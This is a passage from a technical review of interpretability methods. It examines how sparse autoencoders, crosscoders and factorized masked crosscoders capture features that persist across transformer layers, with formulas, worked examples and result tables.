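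| Laptev and colleagues | Closest decoder direction | "Newborn" or unexplained | "Translated" or "processed" |
| Balcells and colleagues | Strongly correlated activations | Passed through | One disappears, another appears |

### The case for keeping the layers separate

Researchers can group redundant latents after training, so redundancy alone does not require a new kind of dictionary. Balcells and colleagues applied a standard community-detection algorithm to their graph of correlated latents. Many of the communities were simple chains with one latent per layer, which a researcher could treat as one unit. Laptev and colleagues used their matches to make Gemma 2 write less about physics. Weakening matched latents at many layers worked better than weakening only the ten latents they had started from, and the results were less sensitive to the strength of the intervention.

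Some apparent duplicates are also worth keeping separate, because a dictionary that merged them for being similar would hide where the network narrows or combines features. Balcells and colleagues describe a latent at layer 2 that is active on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent at layer 4 that is active only on evidence in court. They also found a latent for Estonia at layer 2 that was almost never active unless two latents at layer 1 were, one for places in the Baltic region and one that responds mainly to Estonian names. This resembles a logical AND, though correlations alone can't prove that the network computes it that way. The Bristol researchers made a related argument when they decided against describing a token with one set of active latents for all layers. They reasoned that early vectors mostly represent the token and its position, while later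 ones may represent complex properties of the surrounding text, so a single description may not suit both.

Dictionaries that span layers do not always have better latents than single-layer ones. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well latents could pick out the right category in six text-classification tasks. Standard crosscoders scored 13 to 18 points lower in F1 than per-layer SAEs on three of four language models, and about two points higher on the fourth, GPT-2 small. A modified crosscoder introduced in the paper did better than both. These figures come from single training runs on eight middle layers of each model. Crosscoders have a clearer advantage in describing a whole model's activations with few active latents, as Lindsey and colleagues found when they compared one crosscoder with 18 SAEs.

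Lindsey and colleagues accept that clustering SAE latents by their activations could in theory achieve the same consolidation. They expect it to be difficult in practice because SAE training is partly random, so two runs on identical activations can produce different latents. When a latent at layer 7 has no match at layer 8, the network may have dropped or changed the feature. Alternatively, the SAE at layer 8 may not have learned a latent for it, or may have split it among several latents, none of which correlates strongly with the original. Lindsey and colleagues give no estimate of how often this happens. One control would be to match two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting weights. Only a higher rate of unmatched latents between layers would be evidence of a change in the network.

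Balcells and colleagues looked for missed features in another way. If a feature is still in the stream but the next layer's SAE has no latent for it, it should appear in that SAE's reconstruction error. They measured the component of this error along the direction of the latent that had disappeared. They found no sign of the missing features there and suggested that those features may have split or merged. This is some evidence that the changes are real, but the test looks only along the old direction, so it would also miss a feature whose direction had drifted.

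### Why matching latents cannot show joint computation

These studies give good evidence that features persist across layers and that single-layer dictionaries contain redundant latents. Chains of similar latents appear in GPT-2 small when researchers match latents by activity and in Gemma 2 when they match them by weights, and a latent's meaning often stays recognisable for several layers. The amount of redundancy is uncertain because estimates change with the matching cutoff, the matching criterion and the sparsity of the SAEs. The studies don't establish whether layers compute a feature jointly, because two networks can produce identical activations even if the layers work in parallel in only one of them.

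The "Michael Jordan" illustration can be turned into such a pair. There the second MLP does not use the first one's output. Now let $p$ and $c$ be the player and city coordinates that the first MLP wrote, each 0.5 on both "Michael Jordan" and "New York", and replace the second MLP's neuron for the player with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p + c + M + J - N - Y - 2).$$

On "Michael Jordan" this is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 2 - 2) = 1$, as before, and it is 0 on the other three texts. Without the first MLP's output it would be $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 2 - 2) = 0$, so the second layer now depends on the first. The neuron for the city can be changed in the same way. The residual stream holds the same vectors in both versions, so SAEs trained on it would learn the same latents, and any method of matching latents across layers would give the same matches for both. In both versions, a latent for both names at one layer would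 be replaced at the next by a latent for the player, much as the general "evidence" latent is replaced by the one for court evidence.

Telling the two versions apart requires intervening in the network. Laptev and colleagues subtracted a latent's matched predecessor from the activations and checked whether the latent turned off. Removing the closest match worked better than removing a random choice from the five closest, and removing one predecessor had less effect when others were active too. This is good evidence that the matches are meaningful. But the subtraction removes the feature from both the residual stream and the next MLP's input, so a latent that merely copies the feature forward would also turn off, even if the layer in between had done nothing with it.

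## Crosscoders: one dictionary for many layers

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for many layers at once, so researchers don't have to match latents from separate dictionaries after training. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in October 2024 in a preliminary note and asked readers to treat the results like a presentation at a lab meeting.

### One activation, many encoders and decoders

For each token, the crosscoder takes the residual-stream vectors $h_1, \dots, h_L$ from all the layers it covers and multiplies each by that layer's own encoder matrix. It adds up the products and applies a ReLU to get a single list of latent activations. Each layer then has its own decoder, which tries to rebuild that layer's vector from the shared list:

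$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Latent $i$ therefore has one activation $z_i$ on a token, but a separate decoder vector $d_i^\ell$ for every layer. These vectors can differ in length and direction, so one latent can represent a feature that changes across layers. But the ratio between a latent's strengths at two layers is the same on every token. If the network amplifies a feature between layers 5 and 9 in legal text but not elsewhere, a single latent cannot describe both cases exactly.

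The "Michael Jordan" illustration shows what the summed encoder adds. The first MLP writes the same $(0.5, 0.5)$ on "Michael Jordan", "New York" and "Michael York", and only the second MLP's output differs between them. In a crosscoder covering both MLP outputs, a player latent could read the player coordinate from each and add the two readings. The sums would be 1 on "Michael Jordan", 0 on "New York" and 0.5 on "Michael York", which are the strengths at which the network represents the player. A city latent could likewise read the other coordinate. These two latents would reconstruct both outputs on every text, whereas separate dictionaries needed three.

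### Two ways to charge for several layers

The training loss is the reconstruction error of all the layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_{\ell}\|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell} \|d_i^\ell\|_2.$$

A crosscoder latent may write strongly to one layer and not at all to another, so its decoder columns cannot be fixed at length one as they are in an SAE. The sparsity penalty instead multiplies each activation by the latent's decoder norms.

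The formula sums the norms of a latent's decoder vectors across layers. The obvious alternative is to concatenate those vectors and take the norm of the result, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|_2^2}$. The table gives the penalty under each rule, per unit of activation and of $\lambda$.

| | Sum of the norms | Norm of the joined vector |
|---|---|---|
| One latent writes with norm 1 to nine layers | 9 | 3 |
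| Nine latents write with norm 1 to one layer each | 9 | 9 |
| Extra cost if the nine-layer latent also writes to a tenth layer with norm 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Extra cost if a latent with norm 1 at one layer also writes to another with norm 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

If the penalty sums the decoder norms across layers, one latent spanning nine layers is penalized as much as nine single-layer copies, so merging the copies only frees eight places in the dictionary. Using the norm of the joined vector instead makes the penalty much smaller for a merged latent and adds almost nothing for faint writes to further layers, so it encourages latents that span many layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that this norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model, but they used the sum in all their experiments. The sum keeps the loss comparable with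 that of separate SAEs and is better for finding features specific to particular layers.

The choice of rule also affects which layers a feature appears to be present in. Suppose a feature always has the same strength when it is present, with norms of 1, 0.5 and 0.15 at three layers, and let $\lambda = 0.4$. Minimising the loss with the sum of norms subtracts $\lambda/2 = 0.2$ from each layer's norm, stopping at zero. The latent's decoder norms are then 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so the third layer seems to lack the feature. Minimising the loss with the norm of the joined vector instead multiplies all three norms by about 0.82, giving 0.82, 0.41 and 0.12, which keeps the ratios between layers the same.

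In the illustration, summing the norms does not reward the merging that crosscoders are meant to achieve. On "Michael Jordan", the latent that writes to both MLP outputs has a norm of 0.71 at each, for a total penalty of 1.41. The fragments that single-layer dictionaries learn, a merged latent at the first MLP and a player latent at the second, also have a total penalty of 1.41. On "Michael York", the penalty is 1.41 for the two cross-layer latents and only 0.71 for the fragments. The cross-layer solution is better only in that it uses two latents instead of three, which matters when space in the dictionary is short. If the penalty instead uses the norm of the joined vector, it is 1 for the cross-layer latent on "Michael Jordan", which makes that latent clearly preferable.

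### Which layers a latent may read and write

The design described so far is the acausal crosscoder, in which every latent reads from and writes to every covered layer. The other variants restrict the layers a latent reads from, the layers it writes to, or both.

| Variant | A latent reads from | A latent writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All covered layers | All covered layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
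| Strictly causal | One point in the network | Only what the network computes after that point, such as the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones |
| Windowed | A run of $K$ neighbouring layers | The same $K$ layers |

An SAE is the windowed variant with $K = 1$, and a per-layer transcoder is a strictly causal variant that predicts only one MLP output. Barez and colleagues use "causal" more broadly, for any crosscoder that reconstructs a layer using only that layer and earlier ones.

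The acausal encoder can use activations from layer 12 to decide which latents describe layer 3. This is fine for summarizing what the activations have in common, but not for explaining how the network computes, since layer 3 finishes before layer 12 begins. In the illustration, the player latent identifies what the first MLP contributed to "Michael Jordan" only because the encoder also receives the output of the second. The causal variants rule this out. Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of crosscoder useful for simplifying graphs of how latents affect one another, but left open how to check that such graphs are faithful to the network.

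Strictly causal crosscoders cannot capture what attention computes, because attention brings in information from other tokens and each latent reads only from its own token. Lindsey and colleagues were considering three remedies: treat the attention pattern on a given prompt as fixed and the rest of attention as linear, use weakly causal crosscoders for attention outputs, or develop a more interpretable replacement for attention layers. Researchers later fixed the pattern when using cross-layer transcoders, the strictly causal variant that predicts MLP outputs.

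### One crosscoder against 18 autoencoders

To find out whether crosscoders detect structure shared between layers, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. They rescaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally in the loss, and they kept the sparsity coefficient fixed. For each amount of training compute, they searched for the best combination of latent count and training steps.

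A crosscoder latent takes 18 times as much compute per training step as a single-layer SAE latent because it has an encoder vector and a decoder vector at all 18 layers. A crosscoder with 10,000 latents therefore takes as much compute per step as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the 18 SAEs. Some advantage was expected, because 18 SAEs are a special case of a crosscoder. If each latent reads from and writes to only one layer, the crosscoder's loss is exactly the sum of the SAEs' losses. The crosscoder should therefore do at least as well if training goes well. The size of its advantage is informative because it would be close to zero if the layers had nothing in common. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that much of the structure is redundant across layers, meaning that it is linearly correlated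 from one layer to another.

When training compute was held equal, the SAEs did better instead. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Since each crosscoder latent took 18 times as much compute, this suggests that the crosscoder needed roughly one-ninth as many latents, assuming equal numbers of training steps.

The crosscoder's clearest advantage was in describing the whole model at once. Lindsey and colleagues found that, for the same reconstruction error, it needed far fewer active latents per token than the 18 SAEs combined. The loss shows a smaller difference because the penalty on a latent grows with each layer it writes to, whereas this count includes each latent once. A feature that persists unchanged through all 18 layers adds 18 to the SAEs' count and 1 to the crosscoder's. The comparison therefore confirms that the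 SAEs' latents are redundant, but it doesn't show that the crosscoder groups them correctly. A harder baseline would cluster the SAE latents by activation and count each cluster once.

The loss of windowed crosscoders fell fairly linearly as the window $K$ grew from 1 to the full 18 layers, with no inflection point that would make one window an obvious choice. If most features occupied only three or four neighbouring layers, the loss should have fallen quickly until $K$ reached that size and then levelled off, and a windowed crosscoder might have provided most of the benefit with less compute. With the same compute, a windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller crosscoder that covered all the layers. Lindsey and colleagues consider these results consistent with latents having a broad range of spans.

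The weakly causal crosscoder used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal one and slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs. It needed three to four times as many latents to match the acausal crosscoder. This may be partly because a latent that reads a single layer cannot combine partial evidence from several. In the illustration, a latent that reads only the first MLP's output cannot distinguish the player from the city. Sparse kernels, software that processes only the decoder vectors of active latents, could improve compute efficiency. Causal crosscoders use most of their compute for decoding, so Lindsey and colleagues thought sparse kernels might let them train with less compute than per-layer SAEs.

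### Decoder norms across depth, and drift

The norm (length) of a latent's decoder vector at a given layer shows how strongly the latent contributes to the reconstruction there. Lindsey and colleagues plotted these norms for 50 randomly chosen latents, scaling each latent's largest norm to 1. Most latents' norms peaked at one layer and fell on either side, abruptly for some latents but often gradually. Many latents had substantial norms at most or all of the 18 layers.

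They also trained an acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, and grouped the latents by their decoder norms across all 30 layers. One group covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the later layers. The middle layers had one group for the smallest model and another for the two larger ones. Latents thus tend to belong to the early, middle or late layers. The researchers suggest that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models grow, but they describe the analysis as very preliminary.

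Normalisation and the sum of norms both complicate the reading of these profiles. The residual stream grows longer with depth, and the researchers rescaled each layer separately, so a feature that stays exactly the same shrinks in rescaled units. If the stream doubles in length between layers 5 and 15, the feature's rescaled norm halves, and the latent seems to fade although the network has not removed anything. The sum of norms also shrinks weak contributions to zero, as in the worked example, which can make a feature seem to span fewer layers than it does.

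Third, Lindsey and colleagues caution that a gradual rise in a profile does not prove that several layers computed the feature together, because amplification could also produce the same rise.

The researchers measured how much a latent's direction drifts by comparing its decoder vectors at different layers. One latent's direction changed over about as many layers as its norm took to decay. Another's was fairly stable wherever its norm was appreciable, and a third latent persisted through the entire model while its direction changed rapidly. Across 36 randomly chosen latents, most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the norm stayed high. The researchers concluded that residual connections do not simply relay these features unchanged.

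The network may not cause all of this drift. The decoder vector at each layer fits whatever tends to be present when the latent is active, which may include a new feature that a later layer computes from the old one. Suppose the residual stream represents "Michael Jordan" along $(1, 0)$, and from layer 7 onward the network adds "basketball" along $(0, 1)$ on the same tokens. At layer 7, the sparsity penalty would be 2 with a separate latent for each feature, but 1.41 with a single latent that writes $(1, 1)$. A crosscoder might therefore learn the single latent, whose direction turns by 45 degrees at layer 7 even though the direction of the original feature has not changed.

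To study a single MLP, Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder whose latents read only the stream before the MLP but had to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. When they compared each latent's decoder norms at the two sites, they found three clearly separate clusters of latents, which write only to the stream before the MLP, only to the MLP's output, or to both. The latents that write only to the output are candidates for newly computed features. Because their encoders read from the stream, a researcher can trace their inputs by taking dot products with the decoder vectors of earlier latents, as with a transcoder. One such latent was active on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for particular words of this kind in particular contexts. The researchers report that they often found abstract latents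 built from specific instances in this way, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

The separation between the clusters is evidence that MLPs both pass features along and compute new ones. However, the penalty may have sharpened this separation, because it can reduce a latent's norm at a site to exactly zero when the latent writes only weakly there.

### What later work confirmed and changed

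Crosscoders that compare two models instead of several layers support the concern about zero norms. Such a crosscoder has one decoder for an original model and one for a fine-tuned version, and researchers had interpreted latents with almost no decoder norm in the original as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty can cause a latent to be wrongly attributed to one model. Their results concern models, but the penalty treats layers the same way, so a low decoder norm at a layer is weak evidence that the feature is absent there.

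Many later crosscoders omit the penalty. Demou and colleagues trained standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models using BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch, here an average of 64 per token. Their loss contains only the reconstruction error, so it does not penalize writing to extra layers. Unsurprisingly, the decoder norms were spread almost evenly. The researchers measured the spread by dividing the sum of a latent's norms by the largest, which gives 1 if the latent writes to one layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the average was above 7, although the latents' activations depended mainly on about two layers. The peaks that Lindsey and colleagues found may come partly from their penalty and partly from their wider coverage, since features have less room to appear and fade in eight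 middle layers than in a whole model.

Demou and colleagues also found that standard crosscoders reconstructed activations worse than per-layer SAEs on all four models. The mean squared error was 0.64 against 0.53 on GPT-2 small, and 3.29 against 1.58 on Gemma 2 2B. This does not necessarily contradict the 18-layer experiment, in which Lindsey and colleagues compared equal total numbers of latents. Demou and colleagues' crosscoder had 16,384 latents for all eight layers. If each SAE had the same number, as the shared training settings suggest, the SAEs together had eight times as many latents and could use eight times as many on each token. Still, replacing a set of SAEs with one crosscoder as wide as each one can make the description of each layer less accurate.

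Reconstruction may also get worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained an acausal crosscoder on 17 points before and after the attention and MLP sublayers of a small model that writes simple English stories. The paper measured reconstruction quality by loss recovered, which is 1 if using the reconstructions leaves the model's prediction loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as replacing the MLP's output with zeros. The average was above 0.9 at the first layer and 0.13 at the last. The crosscoder's small size may be partly responsible, since it had only 1,536 latents, twice the width of the residual stream.

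The main aim of that work was to measure how much a crosscoder leaves unexplained even when it reconstructs activations well. Let $f_\ell$ be the function that layer $\ell$ computes, and $K_\ell$ the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. The error at layer $\ell$ then satisfies

$$\|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\| \;\le\; K_\ell\, \|h_{\ell-1} - \hat h_{\ell-1}\| \;+\; \|f_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - \hat h_\ell\|.$$

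The last term compares the real layer's output, when the layer is given the crosscoder's reconstruction of its input, with the crosscoder's reconstruction of that output. The training loss doesn't include this comparison. The term is hard to evaluate because each MLP neuron responds to all active latents together, so the latents don't have separate effects on the next layer. At the average neuron, the strongest latent supplied only 30% of the total input from latents. When the researchers kept only that latent at each neuron, the reconstruction recovered 10% as much loss as before.

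Adding a training penalty on the weaker inputs raised the strongest latent's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. One crosscoder trained this way retained 63% when only the strongest latents were kept. Crosscoders can therefore reconstruct the same activations about equally well but differ greatly in how simply their latents account for the next layer's computation. Even with this penalty, the researchers could not get a useful guarantee about the whole model's performance from a crosscoder.

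The compute needed for training has limited how many layers a crosscoder can cover in large models. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* calls it inefficient to need a separate encoder and decoder at every layer. Causal variants use fewer encoder parameters, but they need many decoder vectors if every layer has its own set of latents. A latent that reads at the first of $L$ layers needs $L$ decoder vectors, one at the second needs $L - 1$, and so on, so one latent per layer takes $L(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors in total. That is 10 for four layers and 171 for 18 layers, where separate SAEs would need 18.

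*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes weakly causal crosscoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each crosscoder covers only four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. With sparse kernels, compute grew approximately linearly with the number of layers, but the parameter count still grew quadratically, so the team had to split the decoder weights across many devices.

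They also started training from SAEs already trained on single layers instead of from random weights. Joining these SAEs directly produced redundant latents, because SAEs at different layers had learned more or less the same concepts. They therefore went through the SAEs from the earliest layer to the latest, and whenever they selected a latent, they excluded the later latents whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector. The combined dictionary had more active latents per token than they wanted, so they gradually lowered the target number over 50,000 steps to keep training stable.

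The crosscoder's decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting values, so McDougall and colleagues inferred that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a multi-layer dictionary must learn. But training from a good starting point can also settle on a nearby solution when a better one lies further away. Comparing this crosscoder with one trained from random weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

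## Do crosscoder latents draw on many layers?

Barez and colleagues credit crosscoders with showing which features persist unchanged through the residual stream and which ones later layers modify. Using crosscoders this way assumes that a latent responds to all the layers it describes. But a latent's decoder vectors show only which layers' activations it helps reconstruct. The encoder determines whether the latent is active, and its input can come almost entirely from one layer. In May 2026, Demou and colleagues measured these two properties separately and concluded that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn features that span layers.

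### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them. Functional coherence has the same form, but replaces the norm at each layer with a measure $S_i^\ell$ of how much the latent's activation depends on that layer:

$$c^{\mathrm{n}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|}{\max_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|}, \qquad c^{\mathrm{f}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}, \qquad S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(h) - z_i(h^{(-\ell)})}{z_i(h) + \epsilon}\right|\right].$$

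$h$ is a token's activations at all $L$ layers, $h^{(-\ell)}$ is the same activations with layer $\ell$'s vector set to zero, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. Both scores range from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to $L$, when all layers count equally.

The table shows an invented latent in a four-layer crosscoder. On this token, its encoder adds up contributions of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 from the four layers, for an activation of 8.

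| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 / 1 = 3.6 |
| Encoder's reading | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Activation with this layer zeroed | 2 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | |
| Relative change | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 |

This latent writes almost equally to four layers but reads mainly from one. The standard crosscoder that Demou and colleagues trained on Pythia 410M shows the same pattern, with an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2.

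### What zeroing a layer measures

A crosscoder's encoder sums one contribution from each layer, so zeroing a layer removes its contribution. Functional coherence therefore measures how the encoder spreads its reading across layers, which may differ from where the feature is present in the network. Suppose a feature persists unchanged through eight layers. One encoder could read it entirely from the first layer, and another could read it equally from all eight. Without interference, the two latents would have the same activations and decoder vectors, so they would reconstruct every layer equally well, but the first would have a functional coherence of 1 and the second would have 8.

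Reading from one layer can even be the better choice. Let $s$ be the strength of a persisting feature. Suppose the encoder's readings at three successive layers are $s + n_1$, $s + n_1 + n_2$ and $s + n_1 + n_2 + n_3$, where each $n$ is independent interference that the layer adds along the same direction. If the encoder weights these readings by $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, which sum to 1, the variance of its error is

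$$\sigma_1^2 + (w_2 + w_3)^2\sigma_2^2 + w_3^2\sigma_3^2,$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of $n_k$. This is smallest when $w_2 = w_3 = 0$. Averaging usually reduces noise, but interference in the residual stream persists just as features do, so reading the later layers only adds more of it. The best possible latent for this feature has a functional coherence of 1. If later layers amplified the feature or removed some of the interference, the best encoder would use them too.

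A latent for digits that Demou and colleagues found in a modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B fits this account. It read from only one of the eight layers (functional coherence 1.0) but wrote to most of them (norm coherence 5.8). Whether a token is a digit is clear from the token itself, so this information is probably available at all eight layers.

Redundancy can also mislead tests that remove one input at a time. *ModelLens* (2026), a study of how to choose an AI model for a task, found that a model's name and description carried overlapping information, so removing either one understated its importance. Shapley analysis, which averages an input's contribution over many subsets of the others, revealed the overlap. Shapley analysis would change little here, because a latent's activation is a plain sum of readings as long as the latent stays active, and for a sum the two methods give the same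 answer. The redundancy is in the layers' activations, and no test that keeps the encoder fixed can reveal it. A better test would train a small linear readout on each layer separately and check how well it predicts the latent's activation.

Replacing a vector with zeros also does more than remove information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes the harm of losing a component's information from that of feeding the rest of the system a misleading value. Suppose the encoder gets a constant reading of 5 from one layer on every token and cancels it with a bias of −5. That layer gives the latent no information about the input, yet zeroing it lowers the activation by up to 5. Substituting the layer's average vector would avoid this.

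The "Michael Jordan" illustration shows a problem with the functional coherence formula. The player latent adds the player coordinates of two MLP outputs. On "Michael Jordan" these are 0.5 and 0.5, so zeroing either layer halves the activation, and functional coherence is 2, the maximum for two layers. On "New York" they are 0.5 and −0.5, so the latent is correctly inactive, but zeroing the second layer raises its activation to 0.5. Since the original activation was 0, the formula divides 0.5 by $10^{-8}$, which gives 50 million. Averaged over both texts, the second layer's score is far larger than the first's, and functional coherence falls to 1, although the latent needs both layers to tell the player from the city.

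Averaging only over tokens on which the latent is active would solve this, but Demou and colleagues mention no such restriction in their formula or their description of the computation, which used 10 million tokens. Without it, a single token on which zeroing a layer turned a latent on at 0.1 would add 1 to that layer's average. Ordinary drops in activation could add at most about 0.004 for a typical latent, which is active on 64 of every 16,384 tokens. Some latents scored as high as 7.1, so tokens on which zeroing a layer turned the latent on probably did not dominate every score. The average of about 2 is still reasonable evidence that standard crosscoders read from few layers, but it is weak evidence that the features themselves are confined to few layers.

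### Factorized weights and masked layers

Demou and colleagues attribute the low scores to two properties of the standard crosscoder. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, with no link between a latent's weights at different layers, and the training loss does not penalise a latent for relying on one layer. Their modified design, the fmxcoder (factorized masked crosscoder), changes both.

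To link the layers, they stack the encoder matrices into a three-dimensional array with one axis for the coordinates of the activation, one for the latents and one for the layers. They then build this array, and the decoder's, from smaller shared pieces. In the simpler of their two versions, the weight with which latent $i$ reads coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{\ell r}.$$

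Each piece $r$ combines a direction in activation space ($W$) with a pattern of strengths across layers ($V$), and $U$ sets how much of the piece each latent uses. The main results use a more flexible version, the tensor ring, which replaces each of the three numbers with a matrix and takes the trace of the matrices' product. This lets the same pattern across layers act differently for different latents.

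The second change is random layer masking. On each training token, each layer's input vector has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight original vectors. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer. Suppose a feature of strength 1 has a decoder vector of length 1 at every layer. A latent that reads only one layer misses the feature on 5% of tokens, with a squared error of 8 each time, so its average error is 0.4. A latent that reads equally from all eight loses only an eighth of its activation for each masked layer, and its average error is about 0.07. Masking therefore favors latents that read from many layers.

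On Pythia 410M, masking layers in a standard crosscoder left functional coherence near 2, as did factorizing the weights without masking. Doing both roughly doubled it. This confirmation is less independent than it seems, because masking trains latents to withstand the same operation used to measure functional coherence.

According to the researchers, masking a standard crosscoder cannot extend a latent to new layers because its weights at each layer are independent. But whenever a latent is active, gradient descent can adjust its encoder vector at every unmasked layer. Factorization also restricts individual latents very little. For Gemma 2 2B, each latent in the tensor ring has 17,440 encoder parameters of its own, compared with 18,432 in the standard crosscoder. Multiplying out the shared pieces gives an ordinary encoder and decoder for each layer, so every fmxcoder is also a possible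 standard crosscoder. Any advantage must therefore come from training, which found weights using the factorized form that it did not find when training the standard crosscoder. All the crosscoders used the same optimiser settings, so tuning the standard one separately might narrow the gap.

### Results on four models

The table compares dictionaries by mean squared reconstruction error, average F1 score on text classification, and the number of latents that a language model judged to represent a meaningful concept. Reconstruction errors are comparable only between dictionaries for the same model. A dash marks a dictionary that the judge did not score.

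| Model | Measure | SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | F1 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| | Semantic latents | – | 160 | – | 2,045 |
| Pythia 410M | Error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | F1 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| | Semantic latents | – | 128 | – | 1,324 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
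| | F1 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| | Semantic latents | – | 399 | – | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| | F1 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |
| | Semantic latents | – | 405 | – | 3,319 |

The fmxcoders reconstructed activations better than standard crosscoders on every model, but the SAE had the lowest error on Gemma 2 2B. Demou and colleagues do not state which layers the SAE figures describe, so the comparison with SAEs is less certain than the comparison between the two kinds of crosscoder.

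Each F1 score comes from the single latent that best separated the classes in one of six tasks, tested on new examples. The tasks included recognising languages, occupations, news topics and sentiment. The standard crosscoder beat the SAE only on GPT-2 small, mostly because of language recognition, where it scored 85.0 against 67.4. Across the other five tasks it was about one point behind.

The fmxcoder without masking had the best F1 on all four models, but its functional coherence on Pythia 410M was no higher than a standard crosscoder's. Masking raised coherence but reduced F1 by 5 to 9 points. When Demou and colleagues raised the chance of masking from 0 to 10% on Pythia 410M, functional coherence rose from about 2 to about 4, while F1 fell by as much as 14 points. The better classification therefore cannot come from latents that draw on more layers. With masking, the simpler factorization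 beat the SAE by only about one point on three of the four models.

The researchers also measured the Wasserstein distance between a latent's activations on positive and negative examples, which is roughly the average amount by which one set of values must move to match the other. The fmxcoders' distances were often tens or hundreds of times larger than the standard crosscoder's. However, this distance depends on the scale of the activations, and the researchers did not fix the length of the decoder vectors. Enlarging a latent's activations and shrinking its decoder vectors to match can therefore increase the distance without changing the reconstruction or F1.

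For the last measure, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, scored the tokens that most strongly activated each latent, once for shared meaning and once for surface patterns such as punctuation. A latent counted as semantic if it scored above 0.7 on meaning and below 0.3 on surface patterns. The masked fmxcoders had 3 to 13 times as many semantic latents as the standard crosscoders. They also had more surface latents on three of the four models, partly because many of the standard crosscoders' latents fitted neither category. GPT-4o-mini didn't score the SAEs or the unmasked fmxcoders, so we can't tell from these counts whether masking caused the increase or whether single-layer dictionaries do worse.

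The clearest evidence linking coherence to meaning is a list of example latents from the masked fmxcoder on Gemma 2 2B. Latents with a functional coherence near 7 responded to verbs of advocacy, negative emotions, or US states and cities, while those at 1.0 responded to digits, closing brackets or fragments of words. These examples, taken from the two extremes of the scale, fit the idea that early layers capture a token's form and later layers its meaning in context, but they don't show that reading more layers makes a latent more meaningful.

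Each main result comes from a single training run, so the differences have no error bars. Demou and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one dictionary size and one sparsity setting. The best masking rate and factorization seem to depend on the model and the data, and the paper gives no way to choose them in advance. The researchers also caution that low-cost judges such as GPT-4o-mini do not always reliably distinguish semantic latents from surface ones. No independent group appears to have published a replication or a critique.

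### When the crosscoder compares two models

Researchers had earlier found related problems in crosscoders that compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. In these crosscoders, a latent counts as exclusive to one model if its decoder norm for the other is near zero.

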